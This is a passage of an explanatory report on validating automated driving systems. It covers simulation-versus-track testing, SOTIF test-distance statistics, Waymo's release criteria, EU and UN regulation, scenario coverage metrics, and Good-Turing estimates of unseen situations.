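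According to *SPHINX* (2026), a hand-designed search space limits the variety of failures that search methods find. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) reports that fixed scenario templates miss failures recorded in real crashes. The second paper uses language models to turn NHTSA's records of automated vehicle crashes into new templates. These templates help with situations that have already caused a crash, and a search can then look for worse versions of them.

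### Does a simulated failure happen on a real road?

Almost all of these searches run in simulation, so a failure may come from an inaccuracy in the simulator. The opposite error, in which the car passes in simulation but fails on the road, is more dangerous. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) measured both errors by repeating simulated scenarios with a real car.

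The researchers used a Lincoln fitted with Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road, hesitated partway and then walked on. A Scenic program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The researchers built a detailed digital copy of the California test track and ran the same driving software in it.

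The car's centre had to stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian's centre, and the car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre. VerifAI drew 1,294 tests from the program, and the car broke the requirement in about 2% of them. The researchers then picked seven tests for the track: two that had failed in simulation, three that had passed but were close to failing tests, and two that had passed with only safe tests around them. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day for about 25 runs, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

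| Test | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distances on the track | Track runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06–6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Failing 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58–3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20–7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40–14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94–6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79–8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36–9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

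Of the eight track runs of tests that had failed in simulation, five also failed (62.5%), and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of tests that had passed in simulation, 14 passed on the track (93.3%). The simulation was therefore a good guide to which tests were worth staging, since only one random test in 50 had failed in simulation. The percentages are rough, though. Even if all the runs were independent, the true failure rate for the first group could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%, and the true pass rate for the second from 68% to nearly 100%.

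The exception among the 15 is the most worrying result. In simulation, the third marginal test kept almost 6 m between car and pedestrian, more than the first safe test did, but one of its track runs was a very near miss at 1.94 m. Judged by its robustness value alone, it would have been one of the safest of the seven. The researchers had classed it as marginal because tests with similar parameters had failed, and those failures gave better warning of the near miss than the robustness value did. When a test passes, an engineer should therefore check the results of tests with similar parameters as well as its robustness value.

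Some of the differences came from the experiment itself, because a person started the dummy by hand after a countdown and it didn't always set off at the right moment. To remove this error, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs five times each, using the actual timings. They compared the car's paths by their worst deviation, counting a metre of distance and a second of delay equally. The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 of these units on average. Even repeated simulations of the same test differed by 1 to 4, because the driving software didn't behave identically each time.

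If the real car's behavior deviates little enough from the simulation, a safety guarantee from the simulator also holds on the road. For example, if the simulated car stays 5 m clear of the limit and the real one never deviates from the simulation by more than 1 m, the real one is safe too. None of the seven tests had a robustness value above 3.5 m in simulation, so deviations of 5 m or more rule out such a guarantee. The researchers reached the same conclusion about their simulator.

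The researchers also looked for the causes of the six failed track runs. In four of them, the car kept switching between giving way and going first. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around it. The sixth ended in a collision because the software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Simulators have improved since 2020, and the driving software was a version from January 2019, so the percentages don't apply to today's systems. Developers can still use the experiment's design, and Waymo's practice of repeating about 70 simulated scenarios on a track is similar.

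### More simulation does not correct a biased simulator

A developer who wants a failure rate must also know whether the simulator's rate is accurate. Zhao and colleagues divide the gap between a simulated and a real estimate into three parts. Two are sampling errors, which shrink as testers run more simulations and collect more road data. The third is the simulator's bias, which extra runs cannot reduce.

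They illustrate this with the 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios from their earlier example. A simulator produces 45 in 2,000, a rate of 2.25% compared with 3.4% in the real scenarios. The developer wants 95% confidence that the two estimates agree to within two percentage points, but the calculation gives only 83%. Doubling the number of simulations raises this to 91%. The simulator passes, narrowly, only after engineers improve it so that it produces 58 near misses in 2,000.

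The developer can then run 50,000 simulations and obtain a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from about 2.7% to 3.0%. This narrow interval applies only to the rate inside the simulator. The 500 real scenarios are compatible with any rate from 1.8% to 5.0%.

The simulated and real cars can also fail at the same rate in different situations, for example if the simulated car has trouble with cyclists and the real one with lorries. And the comparison doesn't work for rare events. If a car has no fatal crashes in 500 real scenarios and none in 2,000 simulated ones, the two rates match however bad the simulator is. Zhao and colleagues conclude that developers also need evidence about the quality of the simulator's physics and how carefully it was built.

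More detailed simulators take more computing time per run. One compromise is to search with a faster, less detailed simulator and check the most dangerous cases with a detailed one. *SimFusion* (2026) is a method for testing with simulators of several levels of fidelity. A two-stage search reduces the time spent on false alarms, but it misses any failure that the faster simulator can't produce.

### When the search finds nothing

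Suppose that failures fill one part in 100,000 of the parameter space. A tester who draws 10,000 scenarios uniformly at random has about a 90% chance of finding none, and would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. (Corso and colleagues quote a general inequality, but it is so conservative for rare events that it gives a figure of 18 billion.) Failures that fill so little of the parameter space could still be common in real driving, and a car might meet them every day if they occur at an ordinary speed in ordinary traffic.

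If 300,000 independent random tests find no failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that failures fill less than one part in 100,000 of the space. An optimiser that finds no failure doesn't provide such a figure, because each scenario it chooses depends on the earlier results. It may find failures in 50 runs if robustness values fall steadily towards them, but if the failures are an isolated pocket surrounded by safe scenarios, it may spend its runs elsewhere and do worse than random sampling.

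The 2025 rules of the ARCH-COMP competition allow each tool ten attempts at each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt, or 15,000 in total. If failures fill one part in 100,000 of the space, random sampling with 15,000 simulations has an 86% chance of missing them. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reports that one tool, DTFAL, found failures in two of the competition's problems where most of the other tools in the 2024 results had found none. Anyone who had used only one of the tools that found none might have concluded that the systems met their requirements.

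An empty search can amount to a proof if the engineer knows how quickly the robustness value can change. In the first cut-in example, it changes by 1 for every metre of gap. If a tester tries every whole number of metres from 15 to 50, the lowest value is 4, and no untested gap is more than half a metre from a tested one. The value therefore can't fall below 3.5 anywhere in that range. In general, if ρ changes by at most L per unit of distance and every untested scenario lies within r of a tested one, then

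ρ ≥ (lowest tested value) − L × r

Corso and colleagues call the largest such distance r the dispersion of a set of tests and list it as one measure of coverage. With many parameters, dispersion shrinks very slowly as tests are added. If 10,000 tests are spread evenly over ten parameters, each parameter gets about two and a half values, which leaves the tests far apart. The engineer also needs a value for L that holds for the whole car. The emergency brake in the second example makes this impossible because ρ jumps by more than 5 at a gap of 12 m, and a learned detector may have many such jumps in places nobody knows about.

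Developers can at least check whether their search works by planting faults in a copy of the software and counting how many the search finds. If it misses half of them, finding nothing in the real software means very little. If it finds them all, finding nothing is some reassurance that the real software has no faults of the same kind.

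## How does the SOTIF standard deal with hazards nobody has listed?

Before a car is released, someone has to decide whether the evidence of its safety is good enough. For malfunctions, such as a broken wire or a failed computer, car makers can follow ISO 26262. But a car can also cause a collision by misreading the scene, even when every sensor works and every program runs as written. In 2022 ISO published a separate standard for such hazards, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

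Suppose a car's emergency brake relies on a radar that measures distance and speed well but height badly. As the car climbs towards a low steel bridge, the radar picks up a strong reflection straight ahead, and the software classifies it as a stopped lorry. Although none of its parts are broken, the car brakes hard when the road ahead is clear, and the driver behind runs into it.

The radar's poor measurement of height is a functional insufficiency, a limit in a system's specification or performance that can lead to dangerous behaviour. Together, the slope and the bridge are the triggering condition, the circumstance that makes this limit dangerous. The same radar might never cause trouble on flat roads without bridges. The insufficiency can also be in the specification. If the engineers never wrote down how the brake should respond to objects above the road, a better radar may not help.

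Regulators have sometimes confused ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, with ISO 26262. German rules require an automated vehicle at a junction to stay more than three seconds away from a collision. A manufacturer that departs from this must carry out a safety evaluation, for which the rules cite ISO 26262. Nolte and colleagues point out that a car pulling out too close to another has a functional insufficiency, so ISO 21448 applies.

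### Four areas

ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car behaves dangerously in them. The examples of unknown scenarios below can only be given with hindsight.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car passes under a bridge on a flat road, as it did in tests. | The car brakes for a bridge at the top of a slope. |
| Unknown | The car would cope with a bridge on a bend, but nobody has checked. | The car would brake for a steel plate over roadworks, but nobody has thought of it. |

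The aim is to make both hazardous areas small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. When a test driver discovers the steel plate, that scenario becomes known but stays hazardous. The engineers then have to improve the car, or restrict where it may drive, to make the scenario harmless.

A repair can also create new hazards. If the engineers stop the car from braking for bridges by making the software ignore weak evidence of an obstacle, the software may also ignore a real lorry. Scenarios that the car used to handle safely then become hazardous, perhaps without anyone noticing.

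Nobody can count the unknown scenarios directly, although statisticians can estimate their total probability under certain assumptions.

### From specification to monitoring

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues summarise the standard's activities in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. Here they are in order, applied to the emergency brake.

| Clause | Activity | Example |
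|---|---|---|
| 5 | Specify and design the system | State when the brake should act and what its sensors can detect |
| 6 | Identify hazards and set acceptance criteria | Decide how often the car may brake for no reason |
| 7 | Look for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions | Find that the radar measures height badly and that bridges matter |
| 8 | Modify the system if necessary | Add a camera check, then start again at clause 5 |
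| 9 | Plan the tests and their targets | Choose track tests, simulations and a distance to drive |
| 10 | Evaluate known scenarios | Drive under bridges of different heights |
| 11 | Evaluate unknown scenarios | Drive long distances in ordinary traffic |
| 12 | Judge whether the system is safe enough | Review all the evidence and recommend for or against release |
| 13 | Monitor the system in use | Compare false braking in customers' cars with the predicted rate |

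Under clause 6, the developer can set a dangerous behaviour aside only if, for each hazard it creates, people can generally control the situation or nobody would come to harm. Braking for no reason can't be set aside, because the driver behind may be unable to stop in time. The analysis must also extend beyond the operational design domain.

Clause 11 of the SOTIF standard deals with unknown scenarios before release. Its recommended methods include searching real traffic for new scenarios and testing a fleet over a long period. Clause 13 helps to find unknown scenarios that remain after release. Clause 7 can also uncover some, but only if an engineer thinks of them.

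Driving in ordinary traffic can expose the car to situations that nobody predicted and that are therefore missing from any list. If the car brakes for a steel plate at roadworks, this counts as a failure even though nobody had listed the plate. But the test drivers have to choose routes that resemble the car's later use, because they will never meet the plate if they avoid roadworks.

### The emergency braking example

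The standard includes an example of how to turn this idea into a distance. Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct it for an emergency brake that sometimes activates unnecessarily. The example requires that the brake cause no more dangerous events than human drivers do, so the benchmark is the rate of rear-end collisions in ordinary traffic.

If drivers in a country cover M kilometres a year and have A rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is

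B = M / A

Suppose they drive 500 billion km and have 250,000 such collisions (invented figures). Then B is 2 million km, and the acceptance criterion is at most one false braking every 2 million km. ISO's example suggests using the highest plausible distance and the lowest plausible number of collisions, which makes human drivers look as safe as possible and the criterion stricter. The developer can tighten it further with a safety factor. Another correction accounts for collisions in the statistics that happened because the driver in front had a good reason to brake.

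The developer then needs a validation target, the test result that counts as evidence of meeting the criterion. ISO's example uses the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events. It assumes a constant average rate and independent events, as RAND's calculation does.

The required distance τ then follows from essentially the same formula as RAND's for a test without failures:

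τ = −ln(α) / r

Here r is the limit on the false braking rate, and α is the developer's accepted probability that a car with exactly that rate passes the test. The table gives the results for a limit of one false braking every 2 million km.

| Confidence (1 − α) | Distance to drive without false braking | Chance that a car exactly at the limit passes | Chance that a car ten times better passes |
|---|---|---|---|
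| 67% | 2.2 million km | 33% | 90% |
| 95% | 6.0 million km | 5% | 74% |
| 99% | 9.2 million km | 1% | 63% |

According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO's example uses 67% confidence, and the standard sets no minimum. That is a weak test, since one car in three that only just meets the limit would pass, as would one in nine with twice the permitted rate. Raising the confidence to 99% multiplies the distance by about 4.2. (The paper gives 4.6, which would be right for a starting point of 63%.)

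If the car brakes falsely even once, it fails the test. The developer can't make up for this by driving further, because a second chance would let more bad cars pass. Depending on how severe the event could have been, the engineers have to modify the system and start a new test.

The benchmark strictly counts every false braking as a collision, although often nobody is close behind. But it is lenient to compare the brake with all human rear-end collisions, since no emergency brake prevents all of them. If the brake prevented 50 of 100 collisions and its false brakings caused 100 new ones, it would meet the criterion even though the total rose to 150.

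A test of 6 million km also has a limited chance of finding any particular rare hazard. If the car meets a dangerous steel plate once every 50 million km on average, the test has only about an 11% chance of including one. Missing it may be tolerable if the result is usually a fright or a dented bumper. For deaths, the developer would need a separate and much stricter criterion, which would again require hundreds of millions of miles of testing.

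### Can the developer drive less?

Driving 6 million km after every change to the sensors is impractical, so Betschinske and colleagues examined ten ways of reducing the distance. The simplest is to account for false brakings that do no harm. Suppose another car is close behind in one false braking out of five, and its driver fails to stop in one of ten such cases. One false braking in 50 then causes a collision. The developer can therefore accept one false braking every 40,000 km, which reduces the test distance from 6 million km to 120,000 km.

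This saving depends on the two fractions. If one false braking in ten causes a collision, the test needs to be five times as long. The method also suits an emergency brake better than a robotaxi, which is always driving and so influences the traffic around it. If a robotaxi often hesitates, other drivers may end up close behind it more often than expected from the statistics.

Another method counts events that come before false braking. The software may wrongly predict a collision many times for each time it brakes, so testers can measure the rate of wrong predictions much sooner. To calculate the rate of false braking, they must also estimate what fraction of these predictions lead to braking. This takes more data, and recordings from an older system may not represent the new one.

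Developers can also use two independent sensing systems and test each to a lower standard. If each fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million cases. This calculation doesn't hold if the systems share a weakness, such as sensors that are both affected by heavy rain. A fully independent second system for the whole emergency brake would usually cost too much.

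Some of the statistical methods shorten testing less than they appear to. Sequential testing lets the tester check the results continuously and stop as soon as they are clear. This helps when a few failures occur, because the test can continue. But to test over less than the minimum distance at 99% confidence, the developer would have to accept a more than 92% chance of failing a car that is good enough to pass. With Bayesian statistics, a commonly used prior reduces the example's 6 million km to 3.8 million without any new evidence about the car. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that switching to Bayesian statistics doesn't by itself justify a shorter test. Knowledge of similar cars could justify one, but there is no accepted way to turn that knowledge into a prior.

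They see more promise in extreme value analysis, which uses near misses to estimate how often collisions occur. Testers record, for example, how close the car came to a collision in each encounter, fit a curve to the closest calls and extend it to actual collisions. Studies by Åsljung and colleagues used far less driving and still obtained results consistent with traffic statistics. But the estimates varied considerably with the measure of closeness, and the curve wouldn't account for a failure with no near misses beforehand.

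Developers can also replay old recordings through new software. This works reasonably well until they change or move a sensor, because the recordings contain what the old sensor detected. In 2021 the supplier ZF announced a system that converts existing recordings into what new sensors would have detected, but Betschinske and colleagues found no public details of how it works.

Scenario tests can reproduce rare events cheaply. But they can replace a given distance of driving only if they cover at least the situations a vehicle would meet over that distance, and the researchers found no agreed threshold for sufficient coverage. Measuring coverage also requires data from real traffic, so some road driving remains necessary.

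Each of the ten methods had gaps or other serious shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving in real traffic. The ratings are the researchers' own judgement. The supplier Continental, which funded the work, would benefit from shorter tests, so the negative result is more credible.

For higher levels of automation, the same calculation gives distances that no developer could drive. A draft of ISO/TS 5083, a newer specification for automated driving, suggests that a Level 3 system needs about as much test driving as current Level 2 systems, which a driver supervises. That amount may be practical, but it doesn't follow from any stated level of risk.

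### How Waymo decides to release a car

Waymo reviews twelve criteria, rather than a single distance or rate, before it releases new software or expands its service. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes them.

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse |
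| Cybersecurity | How easily someone could attack the service, and the likely harm |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system has passed the test for each written requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to emergencies that others cause, against a benchmark such as the attentive driver model |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
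| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | Scenarios that could cause serious injuries |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by their worst plausible result |
| Risk management | Missing requirements and gaps between intended and expected behaviour |
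| Field safety | New problems in service, with the option of suspending it |

Waymo's high severity assessment comes closest to addressing the unknown hazardous area in ISO 21448, which covers dangerous scenarios that nobody has identified. Waymo checks how well its tests cover the dangerous scenarios it can foresee and how the car performs in them. It also judges the unknown scenarios qualitatively, using evidence such as how often it still discovers new ones. A falling discovery rate is encouraging, but it could also mean that the cars drove on easier roads.

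Each criterion has an owner, who proposes targets and reports on the results. A steering committee of senior managers reviews these reports and makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation, so nobody should be able to adjust them after seeing the results. The people who write the safety case are separate from those who run the tests, and another internal reviewer checks for bias. All of them work within the company's own process, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

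The board combines the twelve results by judgement because, according to Favarò and colleagues, a fully quantitative total of the risks from so many sources is not currently achievable. This is more candid than inventing a total, but it makes the decision harder to check. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although a single event has been enough to block a release in the past.

The board also decides how to release the software. It can exclude dense fog, limit the total mileage, allow more miles in one city than another, or introduce the software to a few cars at a time. These limits help against hazards that nobody has listed. Suppose a new release has an unknown fault that causes a serious crash once every 2 million miles on average. If Waymo limits the release to 100,000 miles at first, the chance of such a crash in those miles is about 5%. If the whole fleet used it at once,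 at 4 million miles a week, the expected number of such crashes in the first week would be two.

A limited release reduces the harm from such a fault, but it will usually end before the fault appears. The first 100,000 miles are enough to find a car that brakes for every bridge, but probably not to find a fault as rare as the one in this example. Waymo therefore keeps monitoring after the full release.

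Waymo acknowledges in *Safe to Deploy*, its summary for the public, that the industry has no consensus on how to determine readiness. Other developers could adopt the twelve criteria but would have to choose their own targets, because Waymo doesn't publish its targets in either document.

### Standards for the safety case

Two further standards deal with the argument that connects all this evidence. UL 4600, from the American safety organisation UL, contains criteria for judging whether the safety case for an autonomous product is acceptable. Loba and colleagues note that it doesn't provide a process for building the argument or requirements for its structure. An assessor can use it to find omissions, such as a claim without evidence or a failure to cover the company's safety culture, but it doesn't set a pass mark for the car.

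ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It matters most for learned detectors, which ISO 26262 handles badly. Loba and colleagues cite it to support their view that a developer needs a coherent argument, not just a collection of test reports.

They find that many companies' public safety reports lack such an argument, or only imply one. Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, has published the structure of its argument but not the evidence for its claims. Loba and colleagues would also require developers to explain how they looked for weaknesses in their own reasoning, for example through independent reviews. This is particularly important for unknown hazards, where the developer has to justify a claim about things it hasn't found.

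### What regulators accept

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles. It defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher overall than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Like the two ISO standards, it treats malfunctions and functional insufficiencies separately. The manufacturer must declare that the system is free of unreasonable risk, and the approval authority assesses the evidence.

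The car must handle all "reasonably foreseeable" critical scenarios in its operational design domain. This duty doesn't cover scenarios that nobody could have foreseen, but the manufacturer also needs a process for dealing with new traffic scenarios throughout the system's life. A manufacturer could therefore gain approval without having thought of the steel plate, but would have to act once its cars started braking for one.

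These approvals came with a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of vehicle. In March 2026 the Commission began to lift this limit, starting with cars that park themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits these cars to 30 km/h and requires them to avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in their path. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the tests. Avoiding every collision is more realistic in a car park, where a car can drive slowly past a pillar that might hide a child, than on a city street at 50 km/h.

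The rules adopted at the United Nations in June 2026 consist of two documents for countries with different legal systems. One of them, Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. According to a formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), countries have six months to object to it, so it is not yet in force in early December 2026. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 if no more than a fifth of the participating countries object. UN News had expected the new rules to enter into force after about a month.

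The other document is a global technical regulation, which each country has to implement through its own rules, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. This matters most for the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking approval first. The US government supported the UN rules in Geneva, but that doesn't by itself change American law.

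Both documents rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This approach suits hazards that nobody has listed, since a fixed set of tests could only include known ones. But the result then depends heavily on how well the authorities can judge a safety case. In September, UN experts were still revising the guidance on interpreting the rules, GlobalAutoRegs reports. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the international motoring federation FIA described the regulations as a beginning and not as definitive validation of the technology.

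### Who decides which risk is unreasonable?

The developer has a lot of influence over the threshold its own car must meet. Under the 2022 EU rules, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria and derives the validation targets from them. ISO 21448 permits several justifications for a criterion, such as reducing risk as far as reasonably possible, matching an existing system, or preventing more harm than the car causes. In the braking example, choosing 67% confidence instead of 99% cuts the distance from 9.2 to 2.2 million km. Betschinske and colleagues warn that lowering the confidence without a good reason could count as negligence, but the standard sets no minimum confidence level.

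Comparing the car with human drivers narrows the choice of safety target, but leaves open which drivers to use and whether the car must be safer than them. The EU's definition refers to a manually driven vehicle, whereas the UN rules refer to a competent human driver, which presumably excludes drunk drivers. One provision of the German rules compares the car with the usual risk of local traffic, but another requires tests to show that it is safer than human-driven vehicles, so a car exactly as safe as human drivers would meet only the first.

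An average can also hide who bears the risk. Suppose a fleet prevents 20 deaths a year among car occupants but causes five among cyclists. It saves 15 lives a year overall, but cyclists could fairly call the added risk unreasonable. Koopman and Widen, whose work Nolte and colleagues discuss, argue for reasons like this that definitions of safety should go beyond net harm. Waymo's separate criterion for vulnerable road users partly addresses the problem, although its targets aren't public either.

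The reply is that nobody else can yet set one threshold for every vehicle. A parking system and a motorway lorry create different risks, and if a regulator chose a number too early, it might be impossible to verify or might reward the wrong behaviour. Favarò and colleagues agree that industry and regulators will need common minimum benchmarks, but say the two must first agree on what to measure. Until then, approval authorities can reject weak criteria, and monitoring can reveal whether a developer's predictions were wrong. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 obliges the government to set out safety principles that require automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Giving false or misleading information about safety can be a criminal offence.

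This is a good argument for letting developers propose the threshold, since they know the system best, but not for keeping it secret. Unless a company publishes its targets, outsiders can't tell whether a car passed because it was very safe or because the target was easy. Regulators can also take over the decision one use at a time, as the EU has done for cars that park themselves. Robotaxis will be harder, because an authority can't require them to avoid every collision and would have to state how many it will accept.

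## What can be claimed about situations that no test has reached?

Under ISO 21448, developers have to shrink the set of dangerous situations that nobody has identified, even though they can't list them. They can still make two kinds of claim about such situations. They can estimate how often a car will meet something new from how often it has done so already, which is reliable only to the extent that future traffic resembles past traffic. Or they can prove that the car is safe in every situation that satisfies certain assumptions, tested or not, but the proof doesn't cover situations where those assumptions are false.

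### Has every type of scenario turned up yet?

*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) uses the coupon collector's problem to decide when a developer can stop recording traffic. The problem is how many purchases it takes to complete a set, such as a child's collection of football stickers. The child gets the common stickers quickly but waits a long time for the last few. Even if all 45 stickers in a set are equally common, completing it takes 198 purchases on average. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues sort each recorded scenario into a type, such as a cut-in or a lane change, and count how often each type occurs.

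Unlike the child collecting stickers, a developer doesn't know how many types there are to find. Hauer and colleagues therefore add an imaginary type of scenario and choose how likely it is to occur. They then simulate how many scenarios a developer would need to record for a 99% chance of seeing every type, including the imaginary one. If the developer has already recorded more than that without finding a new type, they have probably not missed one that common.

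In one example, a developer has 50,000 recorded motorway scenarios of 45 types. Seeing a type that makes up one scenario in 10,000 would take about 46,600 recordings, so the developer has enough. Seeing a type that makes up one in 100,000 would take about 513,000, roughly ten times as many as the developer has.

The number of known types makes almost no difference. With 15 types instead of 45, the answer for one in 10,000 is 45,900. Nearly all the time goes on waiting for the rarest type, and the chance of missing a type with probability p in n scenarios is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 1% gives n ≈ 4.6/p, or 46,000 and 460,000 for the two cases. (By this formula the figure of 513,000 is about 11% too high, which doesn't affect the argument.)

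But the 99% applies to a single missing type. If a hundred types were missing, each with a probability of one in 10,000, there would be a 49% chance that at least one had not appeared after 50,000 scenarios. Painsky's *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives a limit that holds for all unseen types at once, however many there are. His example is a count of 58 new cancers among Maori women and girls under 30, which included only 37 of the 75 cancer types in the study, but that doesn't mean the other 38 types don't occur.

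If 50,000 scenarios include no example of a single type chosen in advance, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below one in 16,700. Painsky's formula gives a limit of one in 4,400 on the probability of each unseen type, for all of them at once. This limit doesn't get worse as the number of types grows, because probabilities add up to 100% and so at most 4,400 types can be that common.

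Both calculations treat the recordings as independent samples of the traffic the car will meet. Hauer and colleagues warn that more recording in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios found only in mountains. Three of their four example data sets are artificial. They also say that it is hard to choose a suitable probability for the imaginary scenario type. This choice matters because a developer can stop recording if the probability is set at one in 10,000 but not if it is set at one in 100,000.

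### Coverage of what?

Developers often report coverage, the percentage of something that their scenarios include. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, tried several coverage metrics on more than 40,000 km of driving that drones filmed at six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated car and looked for ten categories of scenario around it, such as a cut-in or a slower vehicle ahead.

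At least one of the ten categories applied during about 75% of the recorded time. During the rest, either no other vehicle was nearby or none was doing anything on the list. Adding an eleventh category, "no vehicle ahead", would raise the coverage to 100%, but the developer would know no more about traffic. De Gelder and colleagues point out that two categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere", would cover 100% of any recording.

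Another version counts the vehicles around the car. Every vehicle in the same lane within 10 m ahead was a main participant in some scenario, but the percentage dropped substantially when the researchers included neighbouring lanes or vehicles behind. A main participant could be behind the car the whole time in only one of the ten categories. This version is more useful because developers can see from it which categories to add.

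They also checked how often each of 18 labels, such as "truck" or "rear left lane", occurred with each of the ten categories. All 180 combinations occurred at least ten times, which counts as full coverage at that threshold. None of the labels describes weather, light or road layout, so recordings made entirely on dry days could have scored the same.

De Gelder and colleagues distinguish coverage from completeness, which concerns whether details are missing. Every moment in the recordings may have a category even if a motorcycle's path is missing. Falsely detected scenarios can also raise coverage. The researchers leave two questions for future work, how to measure completeness and what percentage of coverage would be enough.

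### The chance that the next situation is new

A better question for a developer is how likely the next situation is to be of a type that has never appeared. The total probability of all unseen types is called the missing mass. I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate it while breaking German codes in the Second World War. If f₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once in n observations, then

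missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

Suppose a developer has recorded 50,000 encounters with other road users, and 40 types of encounter appeared exactly once. The chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about 40/50,000, or 0.08%. A car with 200 encounters a day would meet a new type about once every six days, and a fleet of a thousand such cars would meet new types about 160 times on the first day.

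The formula works because any of the 50,000 encounters could have come last. Exactly 40 of them are of a type that doesn't appear among the other 49,999, so 40 in 50,000 would have been of a type not seen before if they had come last. The formula doesn't require guessing how many types exist or how rare they are.

*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) examines how accurate the estimate is. The estimate's average error is at most 0.004 percentage points for 50,000 encounters. Chance matters more, since another 50,000 encounters might easily include 30 or 50 situations that appear only once instead of 40, which would give an estimate of 0.06% or 0.1%. Lee and Böhme also use a search algorithm to find other formulas, whose mean squared error is about 20% lower. Better sampling would help more than these formulas, because if all 50,000 encounters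 come from one city in summer, the estimate applies only to those conditions.

### Finer types give a larger answer

The estimate also depends on how narrowly the developer defines types. If the developer separates each type by weather, light and speed, and 600 of the narrower types appear exactly once, the estimated missing mass rises from 0.08% to 1.2% with the same recordings. If the developer recorded every distance to the centimetre, no two encounters would be alike, and the estimate would be 100%. If the only types were "motorway" and "elsewhere", it would be zero. Splitting types can never lower the estimate, because a type that has appeared once still has only one example after the split.

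Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show the effect in *Blind-Spot Mass* with real data, though not from driving. They used recordings of 14 activities from people wearing motion sensors. Dividing the activities by the tilt of the sensor gave 44 states, and dividing them further by the intensity of the movement gave 78. Their measure, the total probability of all states that have appeared fewer than a chosen number of times, rose with each division. The threshold is a sensible addition to the Good-Turing estimate, since one example of a cyclist in snow is hardly enough to train or test a car.

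Their broader conclusion is weaker. When they divided the motion data still more finely, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. They found the same 95% in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and take the match as evidence of a general property of machine learning. But they could have obtained almost any percentage by dividing the data more or less finely, and when 275 admissions are spread over many diagnoses, few diagnoses will have five cases. They also calculated their results from the frequencies in the sample, which give a probability of zero to any state that never appeared, so the results measure how much of the data is thinly spread but not how much is missing from it.

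For a safety claim, each type of situation should be narrow enough that the car behaves similarly in every case of that type. Engineers can't reliably judge this for a car with a learned detector, so no choice of types is obviously right, and a developer should at least publish the estimate for several choices of types.

### A small missing mass can carry most of the harm

Even a missing mass of 0.08% may be too much. Suppose the car fails dangerously in one in a million encounters of known types and one in a hundred encounters of new types. These figures are invented, but the rate for known types would be lower because engineers have tested those and repaired the faults. In a million encounters overall, new types would then cause about eight failures and known types about one, so nearly 90% of the failures would come from new types, which make up less than a thousandth of the encounters.

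Pal and colleagues propose weighting each state by the harm a failure would do there. This works for rare types of situation with a few examples, but an engineer has no basis for choosing the weight for a type that nobody has thought of.

A cautious assessor could assume that the car fails in every new situation, which makes the missing mass an upper limit on the rate of failures in new types of situation. But if the assessor can accept only one serious failure in 100 million encounters, the missing mass has to be that small too. Showing this would take hundreds of millions of encounters, about as many as counting the failures directly. To claim more with less driving, a developer needs a reason to believe that the car copes with most new situations.

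### Koopman's heavy tail

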